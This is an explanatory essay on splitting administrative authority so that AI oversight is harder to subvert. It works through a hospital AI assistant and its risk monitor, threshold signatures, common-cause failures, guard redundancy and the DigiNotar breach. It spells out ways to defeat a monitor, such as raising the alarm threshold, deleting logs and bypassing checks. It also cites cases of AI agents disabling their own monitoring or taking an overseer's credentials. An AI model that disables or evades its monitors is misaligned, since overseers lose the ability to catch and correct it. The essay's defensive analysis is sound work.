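# Can Removing Single Points of Administrative Authority Make AI Oversight Harder to Subvert?

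## Who can change or switch off the oversight of an AI system

*Oversight* of an AI system means the people, monitoring programs, logs and rules meant to notice and correct what the system or its operators do wrong. Organisations that use AI for consequential work usually have some form of it, such as a person who reviews the output or a second program that checks it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Most research on oversight is about how well it works, for instance whether a tired reviewer will still spot an error.

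Any monitor of an AI system has settings that someone can change, and someone can also turn it off. *Administrative authority* is the practical power to change how a system runs, including its settings, permissions, software, records and shutdown. Often only a few people hold it, sometimes just one, and anyone with enough of it can undo the oversight, however good the reviewers are. An obvious remedy is to divide the authority so that nobody can make the dangerous changes alone. This may make oversight harder to subvert, or it may only move the weak point to the people who share the authority and the bodies that organise them.

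### A hospital assistant and its monitor

Suppose a group of six hospitals runs an AI assistant that reads patient records and drafts medication orders. A monitor, a separate program from a different supplier, gives every draft a risk score from 0 to 100. Drafts that score 70 or more go to a pharmacist, who can stop them. The rest go to the ward, where a doctor routinely confirms them. A log records the drafts, the scores, the pharmacists' decisions and every change of settings. The group's IT department runs both the assistant and the monitor, so the two systems are independent only on paper. The department's administrators have seven powers over them.

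| Power | Ordinary use | Use against oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the assistant's instructions | Adding a new hospital's drug list | Telling the assistant to leave out details that raise the risk score |
| Changing the monitor's alarm threshold | Reducing false alarms | Raising it until nothing reaches a pharmacist |
| Granting exemptions | Letting a research ward follow its own dosing protocol | Exempting the very drug that causes the trouble |
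| Deleting logs | Freeing storage, obeying privacy law | Removing the evidence |
| Installing updates | Fixing faults | Replacing the monitor with a version that scores everything as safe |
| Resetting credentials | Helping a pharmacist who has lost a password | Logging in as the pharmacist |
| Stopping the system | Halting a faulty assistant | Stopping the monitor while the assistant runs on |

Each of these powers has a good reason to exist, but an administrator who can both change the threshold and delete log entries can defeat the oversight. Suppose the assistant has begun to suggest too much of a blood thinner for patients with weak kidneys, and the monitor scores those drafts at about 80, above the threshold of 70. On Friday evening an administrator raises the threshold to 95, and the drafts now reach the ward looking like any others. On Monday the administrator resets the threshold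 to 70 and deletes the weekend's log entries, including the record of both changes. The model hasn't changed, so any test of it would give the same result on Monday as on Friday, and the monitor ran as configured all weekend. Unless someone else kept a copy of the log, an investigator will find only a gap, which the administrator might explain as a storage problem.

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a framework from a security company, distinguishes the power to decide under a rule, the power to change the rule and the power to control the records. In the example, the pharmacist decides under the rule, while the administrator changes the rule and controls the record. Wu and colleagues use the term "evidence-control collapse" for the worst combination, in which the same party can cause an action, suppress every contrary account of it and decide which account is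 official.

Resetting credentials differs from the other powers listed because it gives control over who can use them. One therefore has to ask who may change the threshold, who may change the list of people allowed to do that, and so on until no higher level of authority remains.

The weekend in the example is a case of *capture*, which means gaining enough administrative authority, by theft, pressure, deceit or abuse of office, to defeat oversight. The opposite failure is *blocking*, which means preventing a legitimate action by refusing, or being unavailable, to approve it. If every update to the monitor needs two approvals and one approver is on holiday, a known fault stays unfixed until they return. Requiring another approval makes capture harder and blocking easier. This is a bad trade-off for some powers, such as stopping a faulty assistant in a hospital, because a hospital that needs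 two signatures to do so will sometimes leave the assistant running.

### Outsiders, staff, superiors and AI agents

On 11 March 2026, attackers erased thousands of devices at the US medical technology firm Stryker using the company's own administration software, Microsoft Intune. Intune lets an IT department manage a company's computers and phones from one place, and erasing a device is one of its normal functions. According to UC Today's *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*, the attack would have required high-level administrator accounts, and researchers suspected that the attackers used stolen credentials or escalated from lower-level accounts. A week later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) urged organisations to require approval from a second administrative account before changes such as device wiping. However,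 an attacker who can reset passwords may be able to supply the second account's approval too.

*Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats human overseers as possible targets of attack, using the example of an eye clinic whose AI system helps diagnose retinal disease. An attacker could pose as the clinic's IT support and email a doctor to ask for the password to the remote-access system. With that password, the attacker could enter the clinic's network as the doctor and probably reach the software doctors use to check the AI's results. Someone posing as a patient could also attack without a password if left alone for a minute in the consulting room, by plugging in a device that types commands into the desktop computer.

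Employees already have access that outsiders would have to steal. Topping (2026), in *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*, reports that an engineer locked the company's administrators out of its network in 2023, in an attack that included a demand for $750,000. The engineer was sentenced to 32 months in prison. In 2025, this kind of access was also enough to change the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by the AI company xAI. Someone else may also instigate an employee's attack. Ditz and colleagues include bribery and coercion among the attacks on overseers, and point out that an overseer who can alter the log can hide the result.

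Leaders who misuse their office are harder to guard against because they don't need to steal anything. A hospital director who is short of beds and blames the monitor's alarms for slow discharges can order the alarm threshold raised. In Ditz and colleagues' model, superiors' access is one of three ways into the oversight system, and superiors have more privileges than the overseers. An external advisory board may issue guidelines but has no privileges in the system. They add that in a small clinic, the chief physician and the business director may be the same person. Their six general countermeasures range from intrusion detection to staff training. The one that comes closest to addressing misuse by a director prepares staff to resist coercion and gives them a safe way to report it, which helps but does not reduce the director's power.

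Finally, the administrator may itself be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own using the tools and permissions it has been given. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) observes that an agent with permission to run arbitrary code can do so without its overseer's knowledge. It advises giving each system only the permissions that its task requires, and warns that a capable system might persuade an ill-informed user to grant more. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) likens an agent that disables its own monitoring to an employee who turns off the security cameras before committing fraud. That comparison suggests a deliberate plan, but the paper's warning signs also include an agent proposing to disable safety checks as part of an optimisation. For example, a hospital agent told to speed up the medication system might find that the monitor is slowing it down. Ditz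 and colleagues add that an agent might obtain an overseer's credentials through badly secured connections to its tools, and the system would then attribute everything the agent does to the overseer.

Requiring a second approver should stop a thief with one stolen account, and probably an engineer acting alone. It does much less against a director who employs both approvers, or an agent that controls both their computers.

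### Keys, signatures and roots of trust

Most technical schemes for dividing authority depend on digital signatures. The signer has a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers, and keeps the *private key* secret but can give the *public key* to anyone. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a *digital signature*, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing.

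The hospital's servers can therefore refuse any update to the monitor that lacks the supplier's signature. To check the signature, a server must know that a given public key belongs to the supplier. A second key can certify the first, and a third can certify the second, but the chain has to end in something that the server accepts without further proof, called a *root of trust*. *Roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes such components as "inherently trusted" and concludes that they must be secure by design. Anyone who can replace the root can make the server accept any update.

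A signature also establishes only who made a statement, not whether it is true, as WebOfTrust's glossary entry *root-of-trust* explains. If the supplier signs a bad update, the server will install it.

A *key holder* is a person or body whose cryptographic key or formal approval counts towards authorising an action. The hospital group could make its chief pharmacist and an outside patient-safety body key holders for the alarm threshold, so the monitor accepts a new value only with both signatures. Someone then has to decide who the key holders are, which software they use and which rules count. A body that makes any of these decisions is a *coordinator*.

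### Does division remove the centre or hide it?

Dividing control over oversight protects it when one person is compromised, just as a bank deposit box with two locks and separate key holders does not open for a thief who robs or deceives only one of them. If changing the threshold requires keys held by the pharmacist and the safety body, the administrator cannot quietly change it over a weekend unless both of them give in. Division also has a benefit that does not depend on cryptography, because an attacker who has to recruit a second person must reveal the plan to somebody who may report it.

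Opponents reply that decentralising only makes central control less visible. In December 2023, Nottingham wrote in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* that efforts to decentralise often merely shift centralisation elsewhere, for example into governance or implementation. Many cryptocurrencies were meant to have no central control, yet voting power, funds and control of the code became concentrated. Large cloud providers have spare machines for everything but still rely on one body of code and one control system. The hospital could have the same problem if the pharmacist and the safety body both log in through the IT department's identity service, because the administrator who resets passwords could then log in as both of them.

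The useful unit for this argument is the *trust domain*, which is everything that would be compromised along with a single administrator, employer, credential system or software supplier. Two approvers in the same trust domain count as one. Wu and colleagues make the number of domains depend on the threat, which seems right. The pharmacist and the head of IT have separate passwords on separate systems, so they count as two domains if the threat is a password thief, but as one if it is the director who can dismiss them both.

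The number of trust domains needed to carry out a protected action also depends on the route. Wu and colleagues analysed a protocol from their own company, Havenlon, and found that the ordinary route needed five, while one that began by replacing a certificate needed three. The *recovery path*, the procedure for replacing lost keys or overriding a stuck system, can thus be easier to capture than the ordinary route. They left open whether other routes avoid the final check altogether.

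They propose four tests for a supposedly independent check, and the hospital's two-signature rule could fail all of them. The administrator could change the rule if the list of required signatures is an ordinary setting, and could supply both approvals by resetting credentials. The administrator could perhaps also switch the check off "for maintenance", and could bypass it with an update that has a threshold of 95 built in.

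Dividing authority may still be useful. Nottingham calls technical measures necessary but insufficient, and accepts that some functions need a centre, which may even help when it gives the public one place to direct its limited attention. The two answers disagree about whether it is easier to capture the coordinator, or the recovery path, than the key holders, and this can be investigated.

### What three decades of internet trust can teach

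The internet is the best place to look for evidence, because people there have been dividing trust, and attacking the resulting systems, since the 1990s. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a *certificate authority*, an organisation that uses a digital signature to confirm that a cryptographic key belongs to a named website. Browser and operating-system makers decide which of these authorities their users trust. Other designs had no central authorities, or required several key holders to act together. Criminals and governments have attacked these systems for real gains, and many of the failures are public, often with their dates and technical causes. AI oversight has no comparable record yet, though the internet's record is also incomplete because it contains only the failures that somebody noticed.

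The comparison is weakest in what the signature certifies. A website certificate states that a key belongs to whoever controls a domain name, which others can check. The authority can ask the applicant to put a particular file on the site and then look for it, and a second authority that repeats the check should find the same file. If the certificate is false, outsiders can often prove it. By contrast, two competent pharmacists may disagree for good reasons about whether the hospital's threshold should be 70 or 85, and when the chief pharmacist grants a bad exemption, outsiders may be able to prove only that it turned out badly.

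Proposals for certifying AI agents face the same limit. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that a certificate contain only claims that someone can feasibly know, and doubts that anyone can feasibly know useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) offers cryptographic controls over which agent is acting and what it can do, but not over the content of the data that passes through it. It also assumes that the certificate authorities, people and organisations involved are uncompromised, which is fair for its purposes but excludes the case of an administrator who abuses their authority.

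Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, automatically issues free website certificates to anyone who controls a domain. AI agents have no comparable public service to issue and verify their identities, although the cryptographic standards exist, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). When agents belonging to strangers interact, each therefore has only the other's behaviour to go by, which is easy to fake.

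Still, a good part of the hospital's problem consists of claims that can be checked, such as whether the update came from the supplier, whether both key holders approved the new threshold, and whether anyone has removed entries from the log since Friday. The internet's methods were made to check claims like these, and honest answers would have exposed what the administrator did over the weekend. They would not have shown what the threshold should be. If the chief pharmacist and the safety body both sign for 95, their signatures prove that they approved it, but patients with weak kidneys still get the wrong dose.

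## When dividing authority lowers the chance of capture

How well shared approval protects a system depends on how many people hold a key, how many must sign, and whether a single event could compromise several of them. A short formula covers the first two factors, but the chance of a shared failure is much harder to estimate and often matters more.

### One signature, three or five

Suppose the hospital group gives five people a key to the monitor's alarm threshold: the chief pharmacist, a senior doctor, a ward nurse, an IT manager and an officer of the outside patient-safety body. The group could let any one of them change the setting, or require all five to approve a change. It could also choose a *k-of-n threshold*, a rule that an action needs approval from at least k of n named parties. Assume that an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing any given key holder within a year, and that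 capturing one doesn't change the chance of capturing the others.

If one signature is enough, the attacker fails only when all five people resist. The chance of that is $0.95^5$, or 77%, so the chance of capture is 23%, compared with 5% for a single administrator. For n parties with a risk of p each, the chance of capture is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 100 parties, it reaches 63% even if each party's risk is only 1%. A browser that trusts a hundred certificate authorities, any of which can vouch for any website, has roughly this weakness.

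If all five must sign, the chance of capture drops to $0.05^5$, about one in three million.

Under a 3-of-5 rule the attacker needs at least three people. The chance of capturing three particular people and failing with the other two is $0.05^3 \times 0.95^2$. There are ten ways to pick three people out of five, so the chance of capturing exactly three is 0.113%. Adding the small chances of capturing four or five brings the total to about 0.12%. The same sum for any k, n and p is

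$$P(\text{capture})=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

where $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose i people out of n.

Blocking works the same way in reverse. If each key holder is unavailable with probability q, the hospital cannot make a legitimate change when more than n − k of them are away:

$$P(\text{blocking})=\sum_{j=n-k+1}^{n}\binom{n}{j}q^{j}(1-q)^{n-j}$$

With five key holders, and 5% for both risks, the results mirror each other.

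| Signatures needed | Chance of capture in a year | Chance of blocking on a given occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

A hospital that needed all five signatures for a weekly update would be unable to approve it about twelve times a year. The 3-of-5 rule does about forty times better than a single administrator on both capture and blocking, because its two spare key holders make up for the extra risk of blocking that comes with requiring more signatures.

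These figures assume an attacker who usually fails. If the attacker instead succeeds with each key holder 60% of the time, the chance of capture under the 3-of-5 rule is 68%, higher than the 60% with one administrator. Stolen keys also accumulate. If nobody notices the thefts and the hospital never replaces the keys, each holder's risk over ten years is 40%, and the attacker has a 32% chance of getting at least three keys. Replacing all five every year would cut that to 1.2%.

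### Loosening and tightening

It makes sense for the hospital to require three signatures to loosen oversight, such as by raising the alarm threshold from 70 to 95, but only one to tighten it, such as by lowering the threshold to 60. An improper loosening can hurt patients before anyone notices, while the pharmacists will notice an improper tightening within hours because they will have more drafts to read.

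Some changes are hard to classify. Wu and colleagues count a change as weakening if, for example, it opens a new route to the protected action, lets a route avoid the check, or reduces the number of independent parties the action needs. Adding a sixth key holder while still asking for three signatures nearly doubles the chance of capture, from 0.12% to 0.22%, so the hospital should treat that as loosening too, even though it might look like a precaution.

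Letting anyone stop the system is the extreme case of easy tightening, and it works best when stopping is safe. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control points and signals, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and a lasting disagreement disconnected the system, because the crew had backup procedures for landing without it. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes both. Stopping is less safe in a hospital, where doctors have to write orders by hand if the assistant stops, which is slower and introduces other mistakes.

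If any of the five key holders can stop the assistant, an attacker has a 23% chance each year of gaining the power to do so. Key holders can also stop it by mistake. If each does so once every two years, the hospital has five false stops in that time, and its managers will probably start taking the power away from the people who use it. Making the controls stricter can even weaken oversight. With the alarm threshold at 0, every draft goes to a pharmacist, who will soon approve them without reading them.

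One compromise is to let a single key holder stop the assistant for, say, four hours, but require three signatures to extend the stop or end it early. An attacker with one stolen key could then cause only a short outage, provided that the same key cannot trigger another stop straight away.

### A key that nobody holds

If the 3-of-5 rule is only a setting, an administrator can change it. Building the rule into the key is safer, because then nobody can produce a valid signature without three people's secrets.

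In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret in this way. The paper starts from a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Every group of five must lack the key to some lock that each of the other six can open. This requires one lock for each group of five, or 462 in total, and each scientist needs 252 keys. Shamir's scheme replaces the locks and keys with one number per person.

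Consider a small example with a 2-of-3 rule. The secret is a number from 0 to 10, say 7. The arithmetic uses a clock with eleven hours, numbered 0 to 10, so 12 becomes 1 and −4 becomes 7. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a second number at random, say 5. The first key holder's share is the secret plus 5, the second's is the secret plus twice 5, and the third's is the secret plus three times 5. These add up to 12, 17 and 22, which on the clock are 1, 6 and 0.

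If the first two holders combine their shares, they can subtract 1 from 6 to get the random number, 5. Subtracting 5 from the first share gives −4, which is 7 modulo 11, and 7 is the secret. The first holder alone knows only that the secret plus an unknown number equals 1. All eleven possible secrets fit that equally well, so one share alone gives no information about the secret.

The three shares are points on a straight line, so any two of them determine the line. A 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In practice, the scheme uses clock arithmetic in which the number of hours is more than seventy digits long, so guessing is hopeless.

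Shamir's secret-sharing scheme is vulnerable when someone sets it up, because that person knows the whole secret, and again when someone reassembles the secret to use it. Shamir imagined a company whose executives carry their shares on cards. A signing device accepts any three cards, makes a temporary copy of the company's key, and then destroys the copy. A dishonest executive would need two accomplices to forge a signature. But someone who tampered with the device could make it keep the copy, and one thief would then have the entire key.

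*Threshold signing* removes this danger because the key never exists in one place. It works because the key is a simple combination of the shares. In the example, the first two holders could find the key by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, since 2 × 1 − 6 = −4, which is 7 on the clock. Suppose the message is a number, and signing it means multiplying it by the key. For the message 3, the correct signature is 7 × 3 = 21, or 10 on the clock. To sign without assembling the key, each holder multiplies the message by their own share and announces the result. The first announces 3 × 1 = 3, and the second announces 3 × 6 = 18, or 7 on the clock. Anyone can then double the first result and subtract the second to get 2 × 3 − 7 = −1, or 10 on the clock, which is the correct signature.

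With numbers this simple, an eavesdropper could divide each answer by 3 and recover the shares. Real schemes replace ordinary multiplication with an operation that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. The key holders can also create their shares jointly at the start, so that no one person ever knows the key. They can periodically replace the shares without changing the key. Under a 3-of-5 rule, this makes one or two stolen shares useless.

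### When one event reaches every key

A threshold signature adds little protection if all five key holders sign with the same program on laptops that the IT department manages, because one malicious update could compromise all five shares. Such an update is a *common cause*, a single event or weakness that compromises several supposedly separate parties at once.

Suppose such an event has a 1% chance of happening in a year, and that in the other 99% of cases the key holders face the same separate risks as before. The chance of capture under the 3-of-5 rule is then

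$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.00116 = 0.0111$$

or about 1.1%, almost ten times the earlier figure, and the common cause accounts for about nine-tenths of it. Requiring all five signatures would lower the total only to 1.0%, while raising the chance of blocking to 23%. Halving the risk of the common cause would lower it to about 0.6% and cost nothing in blocking.

The hospital therefore gains more by making the key holders independent of one another than by requiring more signatures. Under a 3-of-5 rule, no employer, software supplier or help desk should control more than two keys. Giving two of the five holders laptops from another supplier would not be enough, since a bad update to the other three would still capture the system. The hospital's choice of key holders has the same flaw, because four of the five work for the group and the director can dismiss all four.

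Engineers have met this problem with spare components. A spare generally reduces the risk of failure somewhat, but components rarely fail independently, for instance because they carry the same load. In *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) disagree with programme managers who assume that adding a spare halves the risk, which is true only if the components fail independently.

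### Testing whether a check is independent

Some common causes are visible in a system's design, and the four tests that the hospital's two-signature rule could fail are a way to look for them. Wu and colleagues illustrate the tests with a signing device that has a built-in check on requests. One team sends the requests, another runs the check and the signing, and a third installs updates. Changing one fact at a time makes the check fail in four ways:

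- **Alter.** The requesting team can rewrite the rule for accepting requests. Every request still passes through the check, so a diagram of the system looks the same as before.
- **Satisfy.** Nobody can change the rule, but it depends entirely on passwords, approvals and other information that the requesting team controls.
- **Disable.** The requesting team can force the check to let every request through.
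- **Bypass.** The update team can install maintenance software that signs without going through the check, and needs nobody else's help to do it.

Another of their examples is a company that releases a payment when any two of three managers approve it. If the managers control their own credentials and a separate department makes the final release, an attacker has to compromise two managers and that department. But if one identity service can reset all three managers' credentials, whoever controls it can supply two approvals alone, even though the payment system still enforces the two-of-three rule correctly.

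If each manager has a 5% risk of capture, a 2-of-3 rule has a 0.7% risk. If the identity service that can reset their credentials also has a 5% risk, the total rises to 5.7%, so the company would be slightly safer with one manager whose credentials nobody else could reset.

Havenlon's own system has a similar weakness, which explains why replacing certificates cut the number of trust domains needed there from five to three. Its hardware check requires signatures from a user and an online service, but the computer that sends the requests can replace their certificates with its own and then produce both signatures itself. Wu and colleagues found no separate approval for replacing the certificates.

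Havenlon, the security vendor that employs all three authors, funded the research. It may benefit if customers come to doubt ordinary approval systems, though the finding about its own product is not favorable. Outsiders cannot verify that finding because the company has not published the software. The payment example and the signing device are constructed cases, so they show how an approval rule can fail but not how often real ones do. The four tests also leave out collusion and shared vulnerabilities, so two approvers may pass them all and still fall for the same trick.

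### Programs that failed together

Even people who never communicate can make the same mistake. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority result. It relies on the 3-of-5 calculation, with programming errors in place of attackers, and it also assumes that the errors are independent.

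Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

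Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the cases right. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 127 cases would have had multiple failures. The excess was roughly 100 standard deviations, far too large to be explained by chance.

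About half of the faults turned up in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Programs from different universities often failed on the same cases, so shared teachers cannot be the whole explanation. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make similar mistakes.

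Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Some caution about the result is fair, because the programs had at most about a thousand lines and the programmers were students, few of whom had worked in the field for long. But the student with the most experience of such systems also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications, and that N-version programming could still be useful if engineers did not assume independence.

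Shared weaknesses are probably more dangerous among approvers than they were among these programs. The test cases were random, so they triggered the programs' common faults only occasionally, while an attacker who discovers a weakness that several approvers share can exploit it every time. If all five hospital key holders trust any request with a help desk ticket number, the attacker can deceive all of them with one convincing ticket.

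Independence is also very difficult to prove. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot confirm it for software that has to be extremely reliable, because the failures are too rare to observe. The hospital would have the same problem, since its 0.12% chance of capture corresponds to about one capture every 860 years. A decade without one would provide almost no evidence of whether the figure is right.

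Interest in N-version programming has returned because AI has made programs cheap to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many AI-written implementations of one specification. How many mistakes these versions share will depend partly on how similar different AI models' errors are.

### Whether more guards mean more security

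After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure in three ways. One of the extra guards could be working for the terrorists. Guards might make less effort because they expect the others to do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. And managers who feel safer might take greater risks, which he called overcompensation.

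When any one guard can do catastrophic harm, adding guards raises the risk. If each has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the risk is about 5% with five guards and 18% with twenty. In CISAC's panel discussion *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan gave the example of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, who was assassinated in 1984. She had received death threats after a crackdown on Sikh separatists, and those responsible for her security added guards. She refused to exclude Sikhs. One of her favourite guards, a Sikh named Beant Singh, and one of the added guards arranged to be on duty together and shot her.

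Shirking can also weaken an approval rule. Suppose one careful approver would miss a fraudulent request 5% of the time. If two approvers each rely on the other to read it properly, and each misses it 25% of the time, both will miss it in 6.25% of cases, which is slightly worse than having one careful approver. The formal model in *Redundancy and Reliability* also shows that free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable.

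The nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn replied that Sagan had shown only that the number of guards needs careful thought. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) points out that a small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, while a larger one can make sure that nobody is alone where one person could cause a disaster. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. In a fight against three attackers, one traitor is a serious problem for a force of five guards but probably not for a force of twenty.

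Under a two-person rule, an attack requires at least two disloyal guards. With twenty guards and a 1% risk each, the chance of having at least two is 1.7%, compared with 18% for at least one, and the two would still have to be on duty together. Indira Gandhi's killers were on duty together, so a rule that two guards must always be present would not have saved her. They also planned the attack together, while the formula assumes that each guard's disloyalty is independent of the others'.

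Bunn also showed that the effect of adding guards depends heavily on assumptions about shirking. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. If each additional guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its previous level, the force's overall effectiveness never falls to zero. With a 5% reduction, the force soon becomes almost completely effective as guards are added. Bunn considered the proportional version more plausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, but nobody had published data that could settle the question.

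Later work did not supply such data. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security force and found that disloyal guards could make expanding the force backfire. In the simulation, shirking made the effect worse, but overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire. However, an earlier version of the model held the capacity to supervise guards constant as their number grew, and this assumption accounts for much of the result. In *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004), the risk analyst George Apostolakis rejected the engineering comparison, arguing that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to protecting nuclear plants.

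Much of the disagreement about approval rules disappears once it is clear whether adding a person means an attacker must capture more people or only has more people to choose from. If the hospital goes from three key holders to ten but still requires only two signatures, the chance of capture rises from 0.7% to 8.6%, as Sagan's warning would suggest. If it also requires more signatures, Bunn's reply is the better guide, as long as the approvers keep reading what they sign.

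An organisation can test that last condition. Bunn recommended testing how guards perform in forces of different sizes during the mock attacks that US nuclear facilities already stage. The hospital could likewise send its key holders an occasional fake request to raise the alarm threshold, with a convincing explanation and a plausible ticket number. If three of them sign, the formula's figure of 0.12% was far too low.

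## Why one breached certificate authority endangered every website

A browser accepts a website's certificate from any one authority on its list, which is a 1-of-n rule. In the summer of 2011, an intruder at a small Dutch authority made false certificates for Google. Someone then used one to intercept connections to Google's services, probably including Gmail, from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

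### How a browser checks a certificate

A website's certificate is a small file that contains its domain name, its public key, a start date, an expiry date and an authority's digital signature over all of these. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem*, describe how browsers use it. When someone opens their bank's website, the check goes roughly like this:

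1. The bank's server sends its certificate together with one or more *intermediate certificates*, in which one authority vouches for the key of another authority below it.
2. The browser compares the domain name in the bank's certificate with the address the customer wanted, and makes sure that the certificate has not expired.
3. It checks the signature on the bank's certificate using the public key in the intermediate certificate.
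4. It checks the signature on the intermediate certificate using the key of the authority above, and continues upwards until it reaches a *root certificate* on a list that came with the browser or operating system.
5. It may also ask the authority's server whether the authority has revoked the certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires.
6. The server proves that it has the matching private key, and the two computers agree on a secret that encrypts the rest of the conversation.

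Intermediate certificates let an authority keep its root key offline and use a separate key for daily work. But an authority can also issue an intermediate certificate to another organisation, which then usually has the same signing power as the root. More than 40% of the authority certificates that Durumeric and colleagues found set no limit on the length of the certificate chain, so their holders could appoint further authorities.

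The browser never checks whether the bank chose this authority. If a German university and Google both controlled a trusted signing certificate, a certificate for google.com from the university would be technically as valid as one from Google. An authority's certificate can include a *name constraint*, which limits the authority to certain addresses, such as those ending in .nl. Only 7 of the 1,832 authority certificates in the study had one.

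### How many organisations had this power

In 2010, the digital rights group EFF scanned the internet and found 651 organisations that could sign certificates for any domain. Durumeric and colleagues scanned it 110 times between June 2012 and August 2013 and found 683. More than 80% of the 683 were not commercial certificate authorities, and they included religious institutions, museums and libraries.

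Some engineers thought such counts were inflated. In a mailing-list thread titled *DNSNMC deprecates Certificate Authorities and fixes HTTPS security*, they argued about 311 organisations that had obtained their certificates through a single German research network. One side said this was one authority counted 300 times. Counting it once reduces the total to 373. An opponent replied that he had an intermediate certificate himself and was as powerful as any authority. Another participant suggested a better measure, the number of organisations that control at least one private key able to sign for any site.

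Nobody seems to have published a recent count on that basis. The newest figures are for root certificates. Microsoft has the longest list and trusts 346 of them, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, which covers incidents up to 2025. Intermediate certificates are less secret than they were in 2013, because authorities must disclose new ones within seven days in CCADB, a database that browser makers share. But Ayer (2025), in *Reliability of "Subordinate CA Owner" Field*, pointed out that CCADB's instructions could be read as letting an authority leave the owner's name blank even when another organisation controls the key. A count from the database could therefore miss some of these organisations.

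### Comodo and DigiNotar

In March 2011, someone attacked Comodo, one of the largest certificate authorities, and obtained false certificates. *Thousands of SSL Certs Issued To Unqualified Names* reports that the attack also hit several of Comodo's registration authorities, which check applicants on a certificate authority's behalf. A man who claimed responsibility said that he still had access to Comodo's resellers and could do it again. He also claimed credit for the attack on DigiNotar that summer. SecurityWeek called the Comodo attack "far less severe" than the one on DigiNotar.

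DigiNotar began in 1998 as a company of Dutch notaries. It sold website certificates and legally binding electronic signatures, and it issued certificates for government services such as vehicle registration. In *Black Tulip* (2012), Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues at the security firm Fox-IT reconstructed the breach for the Dutch interior ministry. They copied the disks of 265 computer systems.

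The company's precautions looked strong. Its certificate servers were in a room that required a hand scan and a PIN to enter, behind other doors that needed separate cards. Two people had to approve each certificate request. The private keys were kept in a special hardware device, which could sign only after an employee activated a key with a smartcard and PIN.

On 17 June, an intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers, at least one of which ran software with a known vulnerability. From there the intruder reached the office network and, on 1 July, the part of the network that held the certificate servers. These had no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder relayed a remote desktop session through other compromised machines and could then operate the servers without entering the room they were in.

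The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July, after failed attempts that began on 2 July. The two-person rule did not prevent this because it applied in the office software, before a request reached the signing server. The server automatically signed any request it received if the right key was active. DigiNotar could produce almost no records of when its staff had activated keys, but some servers had been signing routine lists automatically, which required an active key. The intruder therefore bypassed the check, in the terms of Wu and colleagues' four tests.

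The intruder gained control of all eight certificate servers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates, covering 53 names that included Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and several rival certificate authorities. They could not rule out more, because the servers stored their own logs and the intruder had tampered with them. The intruder could also have made certificates that looked identical to genuine ones, so nobody could rely on any certificate issued from those servers.

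### Forty days of silence

DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, after someone repaired a routine automatic test and it showed certificates that did not match the company's records. Staff revoked the false certificates they could find, found more over the following days and hired a security firm. On 28 July, they noticed that someone in Iran had checked the status of a false certificate. By the end of the month, they believed they had contained the breach, and they had not told the public.

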